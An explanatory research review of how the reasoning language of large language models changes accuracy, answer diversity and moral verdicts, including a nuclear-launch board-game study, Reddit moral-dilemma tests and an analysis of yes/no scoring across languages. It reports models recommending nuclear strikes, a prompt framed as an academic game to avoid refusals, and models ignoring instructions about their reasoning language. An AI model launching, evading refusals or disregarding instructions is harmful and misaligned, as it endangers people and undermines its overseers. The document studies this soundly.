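The losses were large on hard questions and small or absent on school mathematics, but there the models mostly used the requested language already, so the opening had less to change. The figures also come from models with little training in most of these languages, so the losses from forcing a language on them may be larger than for a model that had learned to reason in that language.

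Fine-tuned models offer a better test of whether changing the reasoning language lowers accuracy, although the results are mixed. Qi and colleagues trained a smaller model on as few as 100 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It reasoned in the target language more often, but its accuracy still fell. Jinnai's Japanese model was competitive with English reasoning on most English benchmarks but behind on several Japanese ones.

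Training the Greek models did not make their accuracy collapse, but a loss of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. The best of 15 training variants scored 76.5%, compared with 77.2% before training. However, when Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one variant three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting adjustments and the order of the examples, the scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. With that much variation, they estimate that they would need about 11 runs of each variant to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points.

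Reasoning in Greek also uses more tokens, because Greek text takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. If developers cap a trace's length in tokens, a Greek trace can hold fewer than half as many words as an English one.

Jinnai's model, which reasons in Japanese, scored 86.7% on everyday moral scenarios from Japan. The model it was built from, which reasons in a mixture of languages, scored slightly higher, at 88.3%. Jinnai's model also did worse on moral scenarios from English-speaking countries, translated into Japanese. Jinnai suspects that the training, which was mostly mathematics, programming and logic, weakened the model's social judgment in general. If so, these scores are weak evidence about the effect of the reasoning language itself.

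### Why English reasoning does better, and where it fails

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question. Reasoning in English usually led to more correct answers, and its advantage was larger for questions in low-resource languages and for advanced science questions. When reasoning in English, models also more often checked their results, divided problems into smaller goals and abandoned failed approaches.

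Rewarding models for copying these English habits in other languages could penalise some good reasoning. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) measured 16 properties of reasoning traces in ten languages, including the amount of self-checking and the similarity to an English trace for the same problem. Most properties were associated with correct answers, but the link varied in strength between languages and sometimes reversed. When the researchers used the properties to pick the best of 32 traces, similarity to English worked well but was not the best guide for every model.

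Reasoning in English can also introduce errors, because the model must first work out what the question means in English. Saji and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge which wrong answers came from translation mistakes that reasoning in the original language would have avoided. On school mathematics, it attributed 77% of the errors to translation in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On science questions, the figures were 44% and 33%. These are shares of the wrong answers, so even at the highest rate, a model that is right 90% of the time would get fewer than eight questions in a hundred wrong because of translation.

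Kang and colleagues tested the same weakness more directly by opening each trace with a correct English translation of the question. On school mathematics, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili and from 69.9% to 87.7% in Telugu, while its accuracy in English barely changed. Taking the answer from the trace instead of the final reply made almost no difference. Most of the gap between languages on these problems therefore came from reading the question, and little came from the reasoning or from putting the answer back into Swahili.

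Translating only the questions a model seems to misunderstand can achieve most of the accuracy gain from translating all of them. Kang and colleagues trained a detector to recognise misunderstandings from the model's hidden states and supplied a machine translation only when it detected one. Translating these questions, 19% of the total, raised average accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0%, compared with 89.4% when they translated every question.

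Mathematics problems suit this approach because a good translation preserves everything needed for the answer. Other tasks may depend on details that English reasoning drops. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a small example from a system that answers German questions using German documents. The model left the umlaut out of the river name Südask after reasoning in English but kept it after reasoning in German. Overall, reasoning in the documents' language helped, but forcing the model to reason in German still didn't beat the English reasoning it used by default.

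### More varied answers

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured how the reasoning language affects the variety of answers to open-ended questions, where accuracy doesn't apply. They gave four models 100 such questions in English. They set the reasoning language with a translated opening phrase and used another fixed phrase to make the final answer English. For each question and reasoning language, they collected 15 answers and used a classifier to group equivalent ones. The distinct score is the number of groups divided by 15.

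Reasoning in other languages raised the average score by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 distinct answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English, and 5.4 on average when it reasoned in another language. The number was 4.4 for Chinese, almost the same as for English, and 6.2 for Hebrew. Ratings of this model's answer quality fell only slightly, from 96.8 to 95.8 out of 100, so the extra variety probably wasn't mostly nonsense.

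Xu and Zhang also averaged the hidden states over each trace and found that different reasoning languages occupied separate regions, even in the middle layers. Reasoning in languages further from English tended to produce more varied answers. Some separation is inevitable because the traces contain different words, so separation alone doesn't show that the ideas differ. The answers may vary more in languages far from English because the model has had less training in them.

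Combining answers from several reasoning languages increased the variety further. The combined answers also covered a wider range of cultural knowledge and values than answers produced by reasoning only in English, by making word choice more random, or by asking for diverse answers.

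## Changing the question's language and the reasoning language separately

The language a model reasons in can change the opinions it gives, even when the question and the answer are both in English. Xu and Zhang tested this with multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They scored how evenly a model's 15 answers to each question were spread over the options, from 0 for identical answers to 100 for an even spread. Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 when it always reasoned in English and 59.0 when it used a different language each time. The score doesn't show which opinions became more common. Because the question stayed in English, the results can't be used to compare the effect of the reasoning language with that of the prompt language.

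### Two languages, four conditions

Li and colleagues varied the question's language and the reasoning language separately in a two-by-two design. Each dilemma exists in English and Chinese, and the model reasons about each version in both languages. The reasoning language therefore matches the dilemma's language in two of the four conditions and differs from it in the other two.

Let *Y*(story, reasoning) be the percentage of dilemmas in which a model condemns the narrator, with EN for English and CN for Chinese. The input effect is the average change when only the story's language changes:

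input effect = ( |*Y*(CN, EN) − *Y*(EN, EN)| + |*Y*(CN, CN) − *Y*(EN, CN)| ) / 2

The reasoning effect is the average change when only the reasoning language changes:

reasoning effect = ( |*Y*(EN, CN) − *Y*(EN, EN)| + |*Y*(CN, CN) − *Y*(CN, EN)| ) / 2

For example, Baidu's model Ernie 4.5 condemned these shares of narrators in a set of Reddit stories:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
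|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing only the question's language (down the columns) changes the rate by 2.5 and 2.8 points, so the input effect averages about 2.7 points. Changing only the reasoning language (across the rows) changes it by 21.2 and 26.5 points, so the reasoning effect averages about 23.9 points.

The vertical bars remove the sign of each change, so a model that becomes 5 points harsher with English stories and 5 points more lenient with Chinese ones has an effect of 5, not 0. This is useful in a safety test, where a change in either direction matters, but it also prevents random changes from canceling out.

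### Dilemmas from Reddit and China

The 847 English dilemmas came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers judge whether they acted wrongly. The researchers took another 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark of moral questions and rewrote them as first-person stories in the same style. Nine of the 13 models completed all four conditions. When both the question and the reasoning were in English, the 13 models condemned an average of 39.6% of the Reddit narrators, while Reddit users condemned 53.6%.

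The average reasoning effect was 7.16 points on the Reddit stories and 6.88 on the Chinese dilemmas. The average input effect was 3.46 and 3.34, respectively. Chinese reasoning tended to make verdicts more lenient, and this tendency appeared in both sets in a regression on the individual verdicts. The story's language made some models harsher and others more lenient.

The averages don't match the rates that Li and colleagues list for each model. Applying the same formulas to those rates gives effects of 11.3 points for the reasoning language and 7.2 for the story's language on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Grok 4's Reddit rates look especially doubtful because they change by more than 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, although only 12% of its verdicts flipped. The reasoning effect is larger in every version, but the claim that it is twice as large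 is only approximate.

Li and colleagues also repeated the Reddit test with stories translated by Google Translate. In this run, the figures for individual models do agree with the averages:

| Model | Input effect (points) | Reasoning effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 6.71 | 27.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.78 | 10.41 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.80 | 7.69 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.02 | 4.61 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
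| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| Grok 4 | 2.54 | 2.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.48 | 2.42 |
| Average | 3.35 | 7.79 |

The first three models account for the whole gap. In the other five, both effects average 3.3 points. Reasoning language therefore matters more than the question's language in only some models, even though the average makes it look like a general rule.

### Why flips and rates disagree

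The number of individual verdicts that flipped seems to contradict the main result. On the Reddit stories, changing only the story's language flipped 18.3% of verdicts on average, and changing only the reasoning language flipped 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%. Changing the story's language flipped clearly more verdicts on these dilemmas for Claude, GPT-OSS, Grok and GLM.

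The two measures can disagree because flips in opposite directions cancel in the overall rate but not in the count. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas and each change of language flips 18 verdicts:

| Change | Harsh to lenient | Lenient to harsh | Flips | Change in harsh verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story into Chinese | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Reasoning into Chinese | 13 | 5 | 18 | −8 |

The flip rate is the same in both rows, but only the reasoning language changes how severe the model is overall.

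Ernie's results on the Reddit stories show this pattern. Changing the story's language flipped 28.0% of its verdicts but moved its condemnation rate by less than 3 points, because nearly as many verdicts became harsher as became more lenient. Changing the reasoning language flipped 32.1% and moved the rate by almost 24 points, with about 28 in every 100 verdicts becoming more lenient and only 4 harsher.

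The same imbalance appears across models. Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts on Reddit stories, in which a model judged the same version of a story once while reasoning in English and once while reasoning in Chinese. The verdict flipped from harsh to lenient in 1,710 pairs and from lenient to harsh in 808, for a total of 2,518 flips and a net shift of 6.9 percentage points toward leniency.

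Which measure matters depends on how the model is used. A changed verdict in either direction affects someone who asks for advice about a single quarrel. A company that uses a model to screen thousands of complaints may care more about a shift in the overall rate, which changes how many people the model finds at fault.

Many of the dilemmas whose verdicts flip may be close calls. Li and colleagues found that changing both languages at once flipped 22.3% of the Reddit verdicts. They calculate that 33.4% should flip under at least one of the changes if the two acted independently, and they estimate from the gap that about half of the unstable dilemmas are vulnerable to either change. The calculation isn't quite sound, because a verdict that flips under each change alone may return to its starting point when both happen together. But the similar flip rates suggest that some cases are so borderline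 that almost any rewording can change the verdict, and that Chinese reasoning shifts more of them towards leniency in some models.

### The same priorities, applied more leniently

A model that condemns fewer people may have different moral priorities, or it may have the same priorities but a higher threshold for blame. To distinguish these possibilities, Li and colleagues used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Five language models rated how each story's narrator treated each concern on a scale from −2 to +2, and the researchers took the median. They split authority into family and social authority because the Reddit stories were mostly about families and the Chinese ones about institutions.

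They then fitted an equation to each model's verdicts in each condition, where *p* is the probability that the model condemns the narrator:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × care + *b*₂ × equality + …

Each coefficient shows how strongly one concern affects the verdict, and *b*₀ sets how severe the model is when every rating is zero. The order of the coefficients changed little between languages (mean rank correlation 0.88), but severity changed more. On the Reddit stories, *b*₀ moved by an average of 0.36 when the reasoning language changed and 0.18 when the story's language changed. Ernie's *b*₀ fell from 0.218 to −0.729 when it reasoned in Chinese about English stories, which lowers the probability of condemnation from 55% to 33% for a story with all ratings at zero.

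Li and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. If so, developers could correct the difference by adjusting the models' threshold for blame, which is easier than retraining their values.

This is hard to reconcile with some of their own examples. In the paternity dispute, the model's reasoning moved from equality to loyalty. In another case, a forum moderator deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. The model called this censorship when everything was in English, but when everything was in Chinese it defended the moderator and mentioned China's emphasis on a clean cyberspace. Li and colleagues chose the moderator case because its moral ratings shifted so much, so it may be unusual. Average priorities can also stay stable while the model gives quite different reasons for a few verdicts.

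The correlation is also a coarse measure because it compares only a few coefficients. The one for care is far larger than the rest in nearly every model, so it almost always ranks first. The equation describes only which stories a model condemns, and a model could condemn the same kinds of stories in both languages for different reasons.

### Advice on a nuclear launch

The reasoning language does not always shift decisions towards leniency, and its effect can be much larger. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Rian Touchent had nine models advise a fictional country, Alpha, in a board game. Alpha competes with Beta for a resource, and in each round both choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). Only Alpha can launch, which destroys Beta and wins the game with no risk of retaliation.

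Touchent wrote nine rounds of history in advance and asked each model only for the final move. The prompt doesn't mention civilians, suffering or ethics. It describes the task as an academic game because several models refuse to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons.

The main experiment changed only the language of the prompt and gave no instruction about reasoning. Each condition had 30 runs. These are the launch rates when the two countries are level and when Alpha is already winning easily:

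| Model | Countries level: English → Japanese | Alpha far ahead: English → Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 88% → 97% | 79% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
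| Qwen3-Max | 100% → 87% | 100% → 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83% → 93% | 100% → 87% |

In a third scenario, where Alpha can win only by launching, Opus launched in 90% of runs in English but 43% in Japanese. Sonnet launched in at least 90% of runs in both languages.

The last five models in the table show no clear effect of language. For four of them, the reason may be that they launch almost every time. Gemini Pro's drop from 53% to 13% is a change of about −2 in the log odds, the quantity on the left of Li and colleagues' equation. The same change would take a model that launches 99.9% of the time only to 99.3%, a difference too small to detect in 30 runs. Japanese could therefore make these models less likely to launch without visibly changing the results. That doesn't explain Gemini Flash, whose launch rate had room to fall from 79% but rose slightly.

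To separate the two languages, Touchent ran the scenario in which Alpha is far ahead on Sonnet alone, adding an instruction to think and write all its analysis in English or Japanese:

| | English reasoning | Japanese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

By Li and colleagues' formulas, the reasoning effect is 64.5 points, the average of 56 and 73, and the input effect is 21.5 points, the average of 13 and 30. With 30 runs per condition, each estimate is uncertain by about 13 points either way, which is precise enough to say that reasoning language had the larger effect in this test. The prompt's language probably mattered too, since with Japanese reasoning, the model launched in 11 of 30 runs after an English prompt and only 2 of 30 after a Japanese one.

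The instruction to reason in a particular language had a large effect by itself. With an English prompt and no instruction, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs. Telling it to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, raised this to 93%. That 53-point increase is nearly as large as the 56-point difference between English and Japanese reasoning after an English prompt. Touchent suggests that demanding analysis in English makes the model focus more on strategy. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in four models, where changing how researchers asked for a verdict changed the models' verdicts more often than changing the story did. All four conditions in Touchent's second experiment include the instruction, so the comparison between them is fair, but the 64.5-point difference may not apply to a model that chooses its own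 reasoning language.

### Personas, short answers and translations

A model told to be a native Chinese speaker may give the verdict it predicts someone in China would give. In a test of this explanation, three models answered 30 stories in Chinese under instructions to apply exactly the ethical principles they would use in English. The share of verdicts that flipped from the model's ordinary English verdicts fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude.

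Li and colleagues take the remaining flips as evidence that a persona is only part of the explanation. But the test is very small. Qwen's percentages are consistent with 8 and 7 flips out of 28 valid answers, and Claude's with 3 and 2 out of 26, so each model's reduction could come from a single verdict. Touchent's result is better evidence, because the instruction in that test specifies a language without assigning a nationality and still has a large effect. However, a request to think in Japanese could still lead a model to write as a Japanese person would.

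The Chinese reasoning was also much shorter, with about a quarter as many characters as the English. Some of this is due to the writing system, since a Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, but the models may also have considered fewer points. Shorter explanations tended to come with more lenient verdicts. Li and colleagues did not compare traces of equal length, so they can't rule out that the difference in length caused the difference in verdicts.

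One experiment gives some idea of how much the length of the reasoning could matter. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 dilemmas, first with their reasoning mode off or at its minimum and then with more reasoning. The extra reasoning changed 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. By comparison, changing the reasoning language flipped 12% to 32% of verdicts on Reddit stories. But most of Madur's dilemmas were easier, since all five models agreed on 79 of them without the extra reasoning. Claude also averaged only 33 reasoning tokens, so its reasoning mode added little.

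Poor translation is a more serious problem for the input effect than for the reasoning effect. When a model reads an English story and reasons in Chinese instead of English, the story's wording stays the same, so a poor translation of the story can't explain a different verdict. It also can't explain Sonnet's drop from 93% to 37%, which happened with a single English prompt.

The input effect depends on the translation. Li and colleagues asked for natural, colloquial text adapted to the culture, so YouTube clips became videos on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a "frenemy" became a "plastic sister". Such details could change a verdict. In the run with Google Translate, the average input effect was still about 3.4 points, so one translator's choices are unlikely to explain all of it.

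### When the model ignores the instruction

The models nearly always reasoned in Chinese about English stories when Li and colleagues asked them to, but several complied less often when asked to reason in English about Chinese stories. DeepSeek and Grok complied about three quarters of the time. Ernie, which had by far the largest reasoning effect, complied with 37% of these requests on the Reddit stories and none on the Chinese dilemmas.

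Among the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect 3.5, so the difference remains but is smaller. Among the other three, the reasoning effect was 10.7 points and the input effect 3.1. Half of the comparisons for those three models may therefore be weak evidence about reasoning in English.

Ernie condemned 43.6% of the narrators in Chinese dilemmas when told to reason in English, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. It never followed the instruction to reason in English on these dilemmas, so the wording of the instruction seems to have changed its verdicts by 12 percentage points without changing the language of its reasoning. The persona in the instruction or a switch to English in the short explanation accompanying each verdict could explain the difference.

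*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study that also assigns reasoning languages, says that telling a model which language to reason in can change the length and strategy of its reasoning as well as the language.

### Chance

Li and colleagues ran each condition once, with settings that make a model always choose its most probable token. Repeated runs with these settings can still differ. Madur collected three verdicts per dilemma from each of five models, using these settings for three of them, and found mixed verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 dilemmas. The rate could be higher for Reddit stories, which include more borderline cases.

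Some flips would therefore happen without any change of language, and they would also add to the two effects. If 18% of 847 verdicts flipped at random, with both directions equally likely, the rate of condemnation would move by about 1.2 points on average, in one direction or the other. That is a third of the input effect on the Reddit stories, but far too little to explain Ernie's 24 points or why two thirds of the flips under Chinese reasoning are towards leniency. Repeating each condition several times would show how much of the remaining flip rate is noise.

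### Does the written reasoning cause the decision?

If the content of the reasoning determines the verdict, verdicts should flip less often when the English and Chinese reasoning make similar points. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring how similar in meaning the two texts were in each of their 13,017 pairs. The flip rate was 19.3% overall, 14.5% in the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, and 2.9% among the pairs whose explanations were also highly similar.

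The last figure is less informative than it looks because the models gave their explanation after the verdict, and explanations that justify opposite verdicts will rarely have similar meanings. Selecting pairs with similar explanations therefore mostly selects pairs with the same verdict. The drop from 19.3% to 14.5% is better evidence, and suggests that the content of the reasoning explains part of the effect. The rest could come from noise, an imprecise measure of similarity, or the influence of language on the verdict itself.

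The order of the text is an even bigger problem in the nuclear game. Touchent had Sonnet write a message, then its chosen level, and then its reasoning. Unless Sonnet reasoned privately first, it had already chosen whether to launch when it wrote the visible reasoning. Touchent acknowledges that any private reasoning could have been in a different language from the visible text.

The visible reasoning does differ between languages. With Alpha far ahead, 80% of Sonnet's Japanese responses and 43% of its English ones contained words about morality, victims or excessive force. In one Japanese response, Sonnet declined to launch because there was no reason to accept "the moral cost". In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs that contained such words and in 11 of the 17 that didn't. Touchent sees this as a sign that moral vocabulary reflects a way of reasoning, but a model that has just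 chosen not to launch would also be more likely to write about lives and ethics.

Touchent suspects that the restraint comes from the way Japanese texts discuss the atomic bombings. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for everyday things that went through the bombings, such as pianos and streetcars. However, Hiroshima appears only once in 8,646 responses across all models and languages. French also reduced Sonnet's launches from 40% to 0% when Alpha was far ahead, though not when the countries were level. A link to Japanese history might explain why the Japanese effect is broader, but the experiment doesn't test this.

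### The comparison with bilingual people

Bilingual people tend to shift towards utilitarian choices when they use a foreign language, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) summarises research on it by Costa and colleagues in 2014 and by later teams. The effect apparently occurs because a foreign language provokes less emotion. It seems to be weaker in people who speak the language well and feel at home in its culture, and it also depends on the type of dilemma.

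*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) reports that models show different biases in different languages when resolving dilemmas. Li and colleagues see a parallel with their own results and suggest that models may learn such differences from human texts. If so, the shift might not be a failure of training, but users would still get different verdicts in different languages without knowing it.

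The parallel doesn't hold. A model has no native language in the human sense, and the closest equivalent for most models is English, the language of most of their training text. If reasoning in Japanese or French affected Sonnet the way a foreign language affects people, its reasoning should have been more detached than in English, but it contained moral language about twice as often.

The human experiments also measured utilitarian choices, which accept harm to some people for a better total result, whereas Li and colleagues measured how often a model blames someone. These are separate tendencies, since a utilitarian can be harsh or lenient about a family quarrel. The human experiments varied the language of the dilemma, while the largest effects in models came from changing the language of the reasoning.

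A foreign-language effect should also depend on which languages are foreign to the model. Li and colleagues couldn't test this because they used only English and Chinese. The leniency could be specific to Chinese, occur in any language other than English, or arise whenever the languages are mixed. Testing the same dilemmas in French, Arabic and Japanese would help to separate these possibilities.

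### Keeping the reasoning fixed

The instructions in both studies could affect the language of the final answer as well as the language of the reasoning. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that keeps the reasoning identical and changes only the language of the answer. A search of arXiv, where researchers in this field post most of their papers, found no such study.

In the closest experiment, reported in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models solve school mathematics problems in 11 languages, reasoning in the language of the question. They then inserted the reasoning trace from one language into the same problem in another and asked for the final answer immediately. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 40% of the Chinese problems right with Telugu traces, but 87% of the Telugu problems right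 with Chinese traces.

The trace therefore strongly affected the results, but the prompt language still mattered when the trace was identical. With traces in Swahili, the model solved 26% of the problems when they were written in Swahili and 33% when they were written in English. Zhao and colleagues also translated the Swahili and Telugu traces into English, and the model usually did better with the translations, even though the steps were meant to be the same. So translating a trace can change the result, at least on tasks with a correct answer.

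The same method could work for moral verdicts. A researcher could give the model the same reasoning trace about the paternity dispute twice, asking for the verdict once in English and once in Chinese. The trace would have to stop before its conclusion, or the model could simply copy the verdict.

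## When a different answer is not a different judgment

Researchers who compare a model's judgments across languages have to turn each reply into a number. They usually ask the model to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", then count each "yes" as approval and compare approval rates between languages. This works only if "yes" always means the same thing. A model could make the same judgment about a story in English and Japanese but start its reply with "yes" in one language and "no" in the other, and the scores would then show opposite judgments.

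### What "yes" affirms

Some tests take the option most likely to be the model's first token as its answer, instead of using its full reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that this option often differs from the answer in that reply, which may begin with "Sure" or turn out to be a refusal. Instructing the model to start with an option letter didn't remove the mismatch.

The opening word of a full reply can also mislead, especially after a negative question. Suppose a story describes something Finn did, and the question is "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" These are the usual one-word answers in four languages:

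| Language | "I do agree" | "I do not agree" |
|---|---|---|
| English | "yes" or "no" | "yes" or "no" |
| Japanese | *iie* ("no") | *hai* ("yes") |
| German | *doch* | *ja* ("yes") or *nein* ("no") |
| French | *si* | usually *non* ("no") |

English is the least clear of the four. Goodhue and Wagner, in *Intonation, yes and no*, discuss the question "Is Jane not coming?" Someone who thinks she isn't coming can answer either "Yes, she isn't" or "No, she isn't". When the negation moves to the front, as in "Isn't Jane coming?", "yes" can only mean that she is.

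In Japanese, *hai* confirms what the question proposes, so in reply to "Don't you agree?" it means "Right, I don't agree". German and French have a word for contradicting a negative statement, but German speakers differ on how to confirm one. In *Puzzling response particles*, Claus, Meijer and colleagues (2017) asked German speakers to rate responses to negative statements. Most found *ja* more acceptable than *nein* as a confirmation, while some preferred *nein*.

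When the question is negative, such as "Do you not agree?", "yes" can mean opposite things in different languages. Linguists call an answering system polarity-based if "yes" means "I agree" and truth-based if it means "Right, I don't agree." The Japanese *hai* is truth-based, so a program that always counts "yes" as agreement would score it backwards on these questions.

### Reading the same reply twice

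Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, measured how much this matters in language models. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models to questions about short moral stories. They used up to 105 stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 in Korean and French. Some questions were plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and some negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). Every question was also asked with "right" in place of "wrong". Depending on the instruction, the models answered with a sentence in their own words, began a sentence with a verdict or with yes or no, or chose a letter that stood for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

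The researchers classified the replies that began with yes or no in two ways. First, they applied a fixed rule to the opening word alone, using the polarity-based system and counting *doch* and *si* as "yes". Second, they had a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the whole sentence and record which side it took. Both methods used the same text, so a difference between their results can't come from a change in the answering model's judgment.

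The two readings differed on 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Three judge configurations with more reasoning re-examined a sample of these disagreements. Their verdicts matched the sentence reading in 93% to 96% of the negative cases but only about half of the plain ones, so some of the 3.3% comes from mistakes by the original judge. Native readers of four languages checked 400 replies, agreed with the judge on 95.5%, and never recorded the opposite verdict.

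Huang and colleagues then compared story profiles, each of which lists one model's scores for all the stories in one language. When the question was negative, profiles based on the opening word of each reply had a median correlation of only 0.67 with profiles based on the full sentences of the same replies. The full-sentence profiles had a median correlation of 0.94 with profiles from answers the models wrote freely. The negative question therefore left the judgments largely unchanged and mainly changed what the opening word meant.

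A separate scoring rule for each language wouldn't solve the problem. After English questions such as "Do you not agree?", the models' opening words fitted the polarity-based system in 22% of replies on average, compared with 99% after "Don't you think it was wrong?" Goodhue and Wagner describe a similar contrast in people. For the Japanese counterparts of "Do you not agree?", the figure was 42%, higher than in English, although linguists usually class English as polarity-based and Japanese as truth-based. When asked "Do you not oppose?" in Japanese, Claude Opus 5 mostly followed the polarity-based system, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly followed the truth-based one. Scoring the opening word would mean working out what it means for each model, language and phrasing, so it is easier to read the full sentence.

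### The preference for "no"

Plain questions avoid most of this confusion, but models still lean towards certain answers whatever the story. To separate this lean from the judgment, Huang and colleagues combine the two wordings. Let *q*₁ be the share of clear replies that call the act wrong when the question contains "wrong", and *q*₂ the share that call it wrong when the question contains "right". The judgment *s* and the wording bias *b* are:

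*s* = (*q*₁ + *q*₂) / 2

*b* = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) / 2

Here is an invented example in which a model judges one story in two languages:

| | "Was it wrong?" Answers "yes" | "Was it right?" Answers "no" | *s* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 60% | 80% | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Language B | 68% | 72% | 0.70 | −0.02 |

The model makes the same judgment in both languages. But it would seem 8 points harsher in Language B if a researcher asked only "Was it wrong?" and 8 points more lenient if they asked only "Was it right?"

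In the experiment, *b* was negative for plain questions in all 48 combinations of model and language, indicating a preference for "no". The average was −0.11, so changing the wording moved the score by 22 points. The models' averages across languages ranged from −0.05 for two of OpenAI's models to −0.19 for Qwen3.8. The size of the preference depended heavily on the particular combination of model and language, so researchers can't measure it in English and subtract it from results in other languages. If *b* differed by 0.07 between two languages, a test with one wording would show a 7-point gap between them. That is as large as the average effect of reasoning language that Li and colleagues reported for the Reddit stories.

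By contrast, people who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for this tendency in English, German and Polish, and found that they leaned towards "no" whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Cheung, a co-author of an earlier study of the yes-no bias, told 404 Media that the bias was surprising because humans don't show it. The earlier study suggests that post-training may introduce or amplify it.

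Some of the preference for "no" may be reasonable, since "right" and "wrong" are not exact opposites. If Finn merely wore odd socks, "no" is a sensible answer to both questions. The preference was stronger for stories about acceptable behaviour than for clear violations. Huang and colleagues accept that *s* and *b* don't cleanly separate judgment from bias.

### The preference for the second option

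Having models answer with letters that stand for full statements avoids the words "yes" and "no" but introduces other preferences. The models leaned towards the statement listed second by 0.05 on average, so a statement was about 10 percentage points more likely to be chosen when listed second than when listed first. This lean was 0.12 for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 0.01 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models also leaned by 0.08 towards the statement that repeated the word used in the question. Swapping the order of the options doesn't correct for this preference for repeated wording, so a test has to vary the wording as well.

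Asking a question in both wordings can still fail to reveal a bias in yes/no answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on English dilemmas, asking whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, showed almost no bias on this test. But when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", it leaned strongly towards whichever letter stood for the affirmative answer (0.42 out of a maximum of 1). A preference for the word "no" had probably cancelled this bias in the yes/no version.

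Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text and had another model classify them. The classifications had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same actions. Free text is therefore a useful check on yes/no and letter answers, although the result depends on the classifying model.

### The same model in another language

With most of these preferences averaged out, Huang and colleagues compared the profiles from the letter answers to plain questions and found that, on average, judgments differed less between languages than between models. Profiles of the same model in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two models in the same language. The average difference in a story's score was 0.10 between languages and 0.15 between models.

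The two correlations are close partly because every model condemns the clear violations and accepts the harmless acts. Among acceptable stories alone, the correlation was 0.79 for the same model in another language and 0.69 for a different model. Among violations, the same model was no closer than a different one (0.43 and 0.46).

The researchers removed what the models have in common by subtracting the average score that all models gave each story in each language, and then each model's own average. The remaining scores show which stories a model judges unusually harshly or leniently. For each of the 48 adjusted profiles, the researchers found the most similar one among the other 47. In 39 cases, it belonged to the same model in another language. Chance would produce about five such matches, since each model has five other profiles.

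With free sentences, the number fell to 15 of 48, possibly because the scores were less detailed. With free sentences, 81% of story scores were exactly 0 or 1, compared with 49% for letters, which leaves less room for small differences between models. The fall might also mean that models are identified partly by how they choose between letters, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

These results fit the polyglot picture better than the multitude picture, because a model's pattern of judgments often stays similar when the language changes. How similar it stays varies by model. The adjusted profiles of GPT-6.1 sol correlated at 0.69 to 0.97 between languages, and those of Qwen3.8 at only 0.14 to 0.50. Most of the models answered without a reasoning trace, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning language, which was the larger influence in some models in the two-by-two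 experiments.

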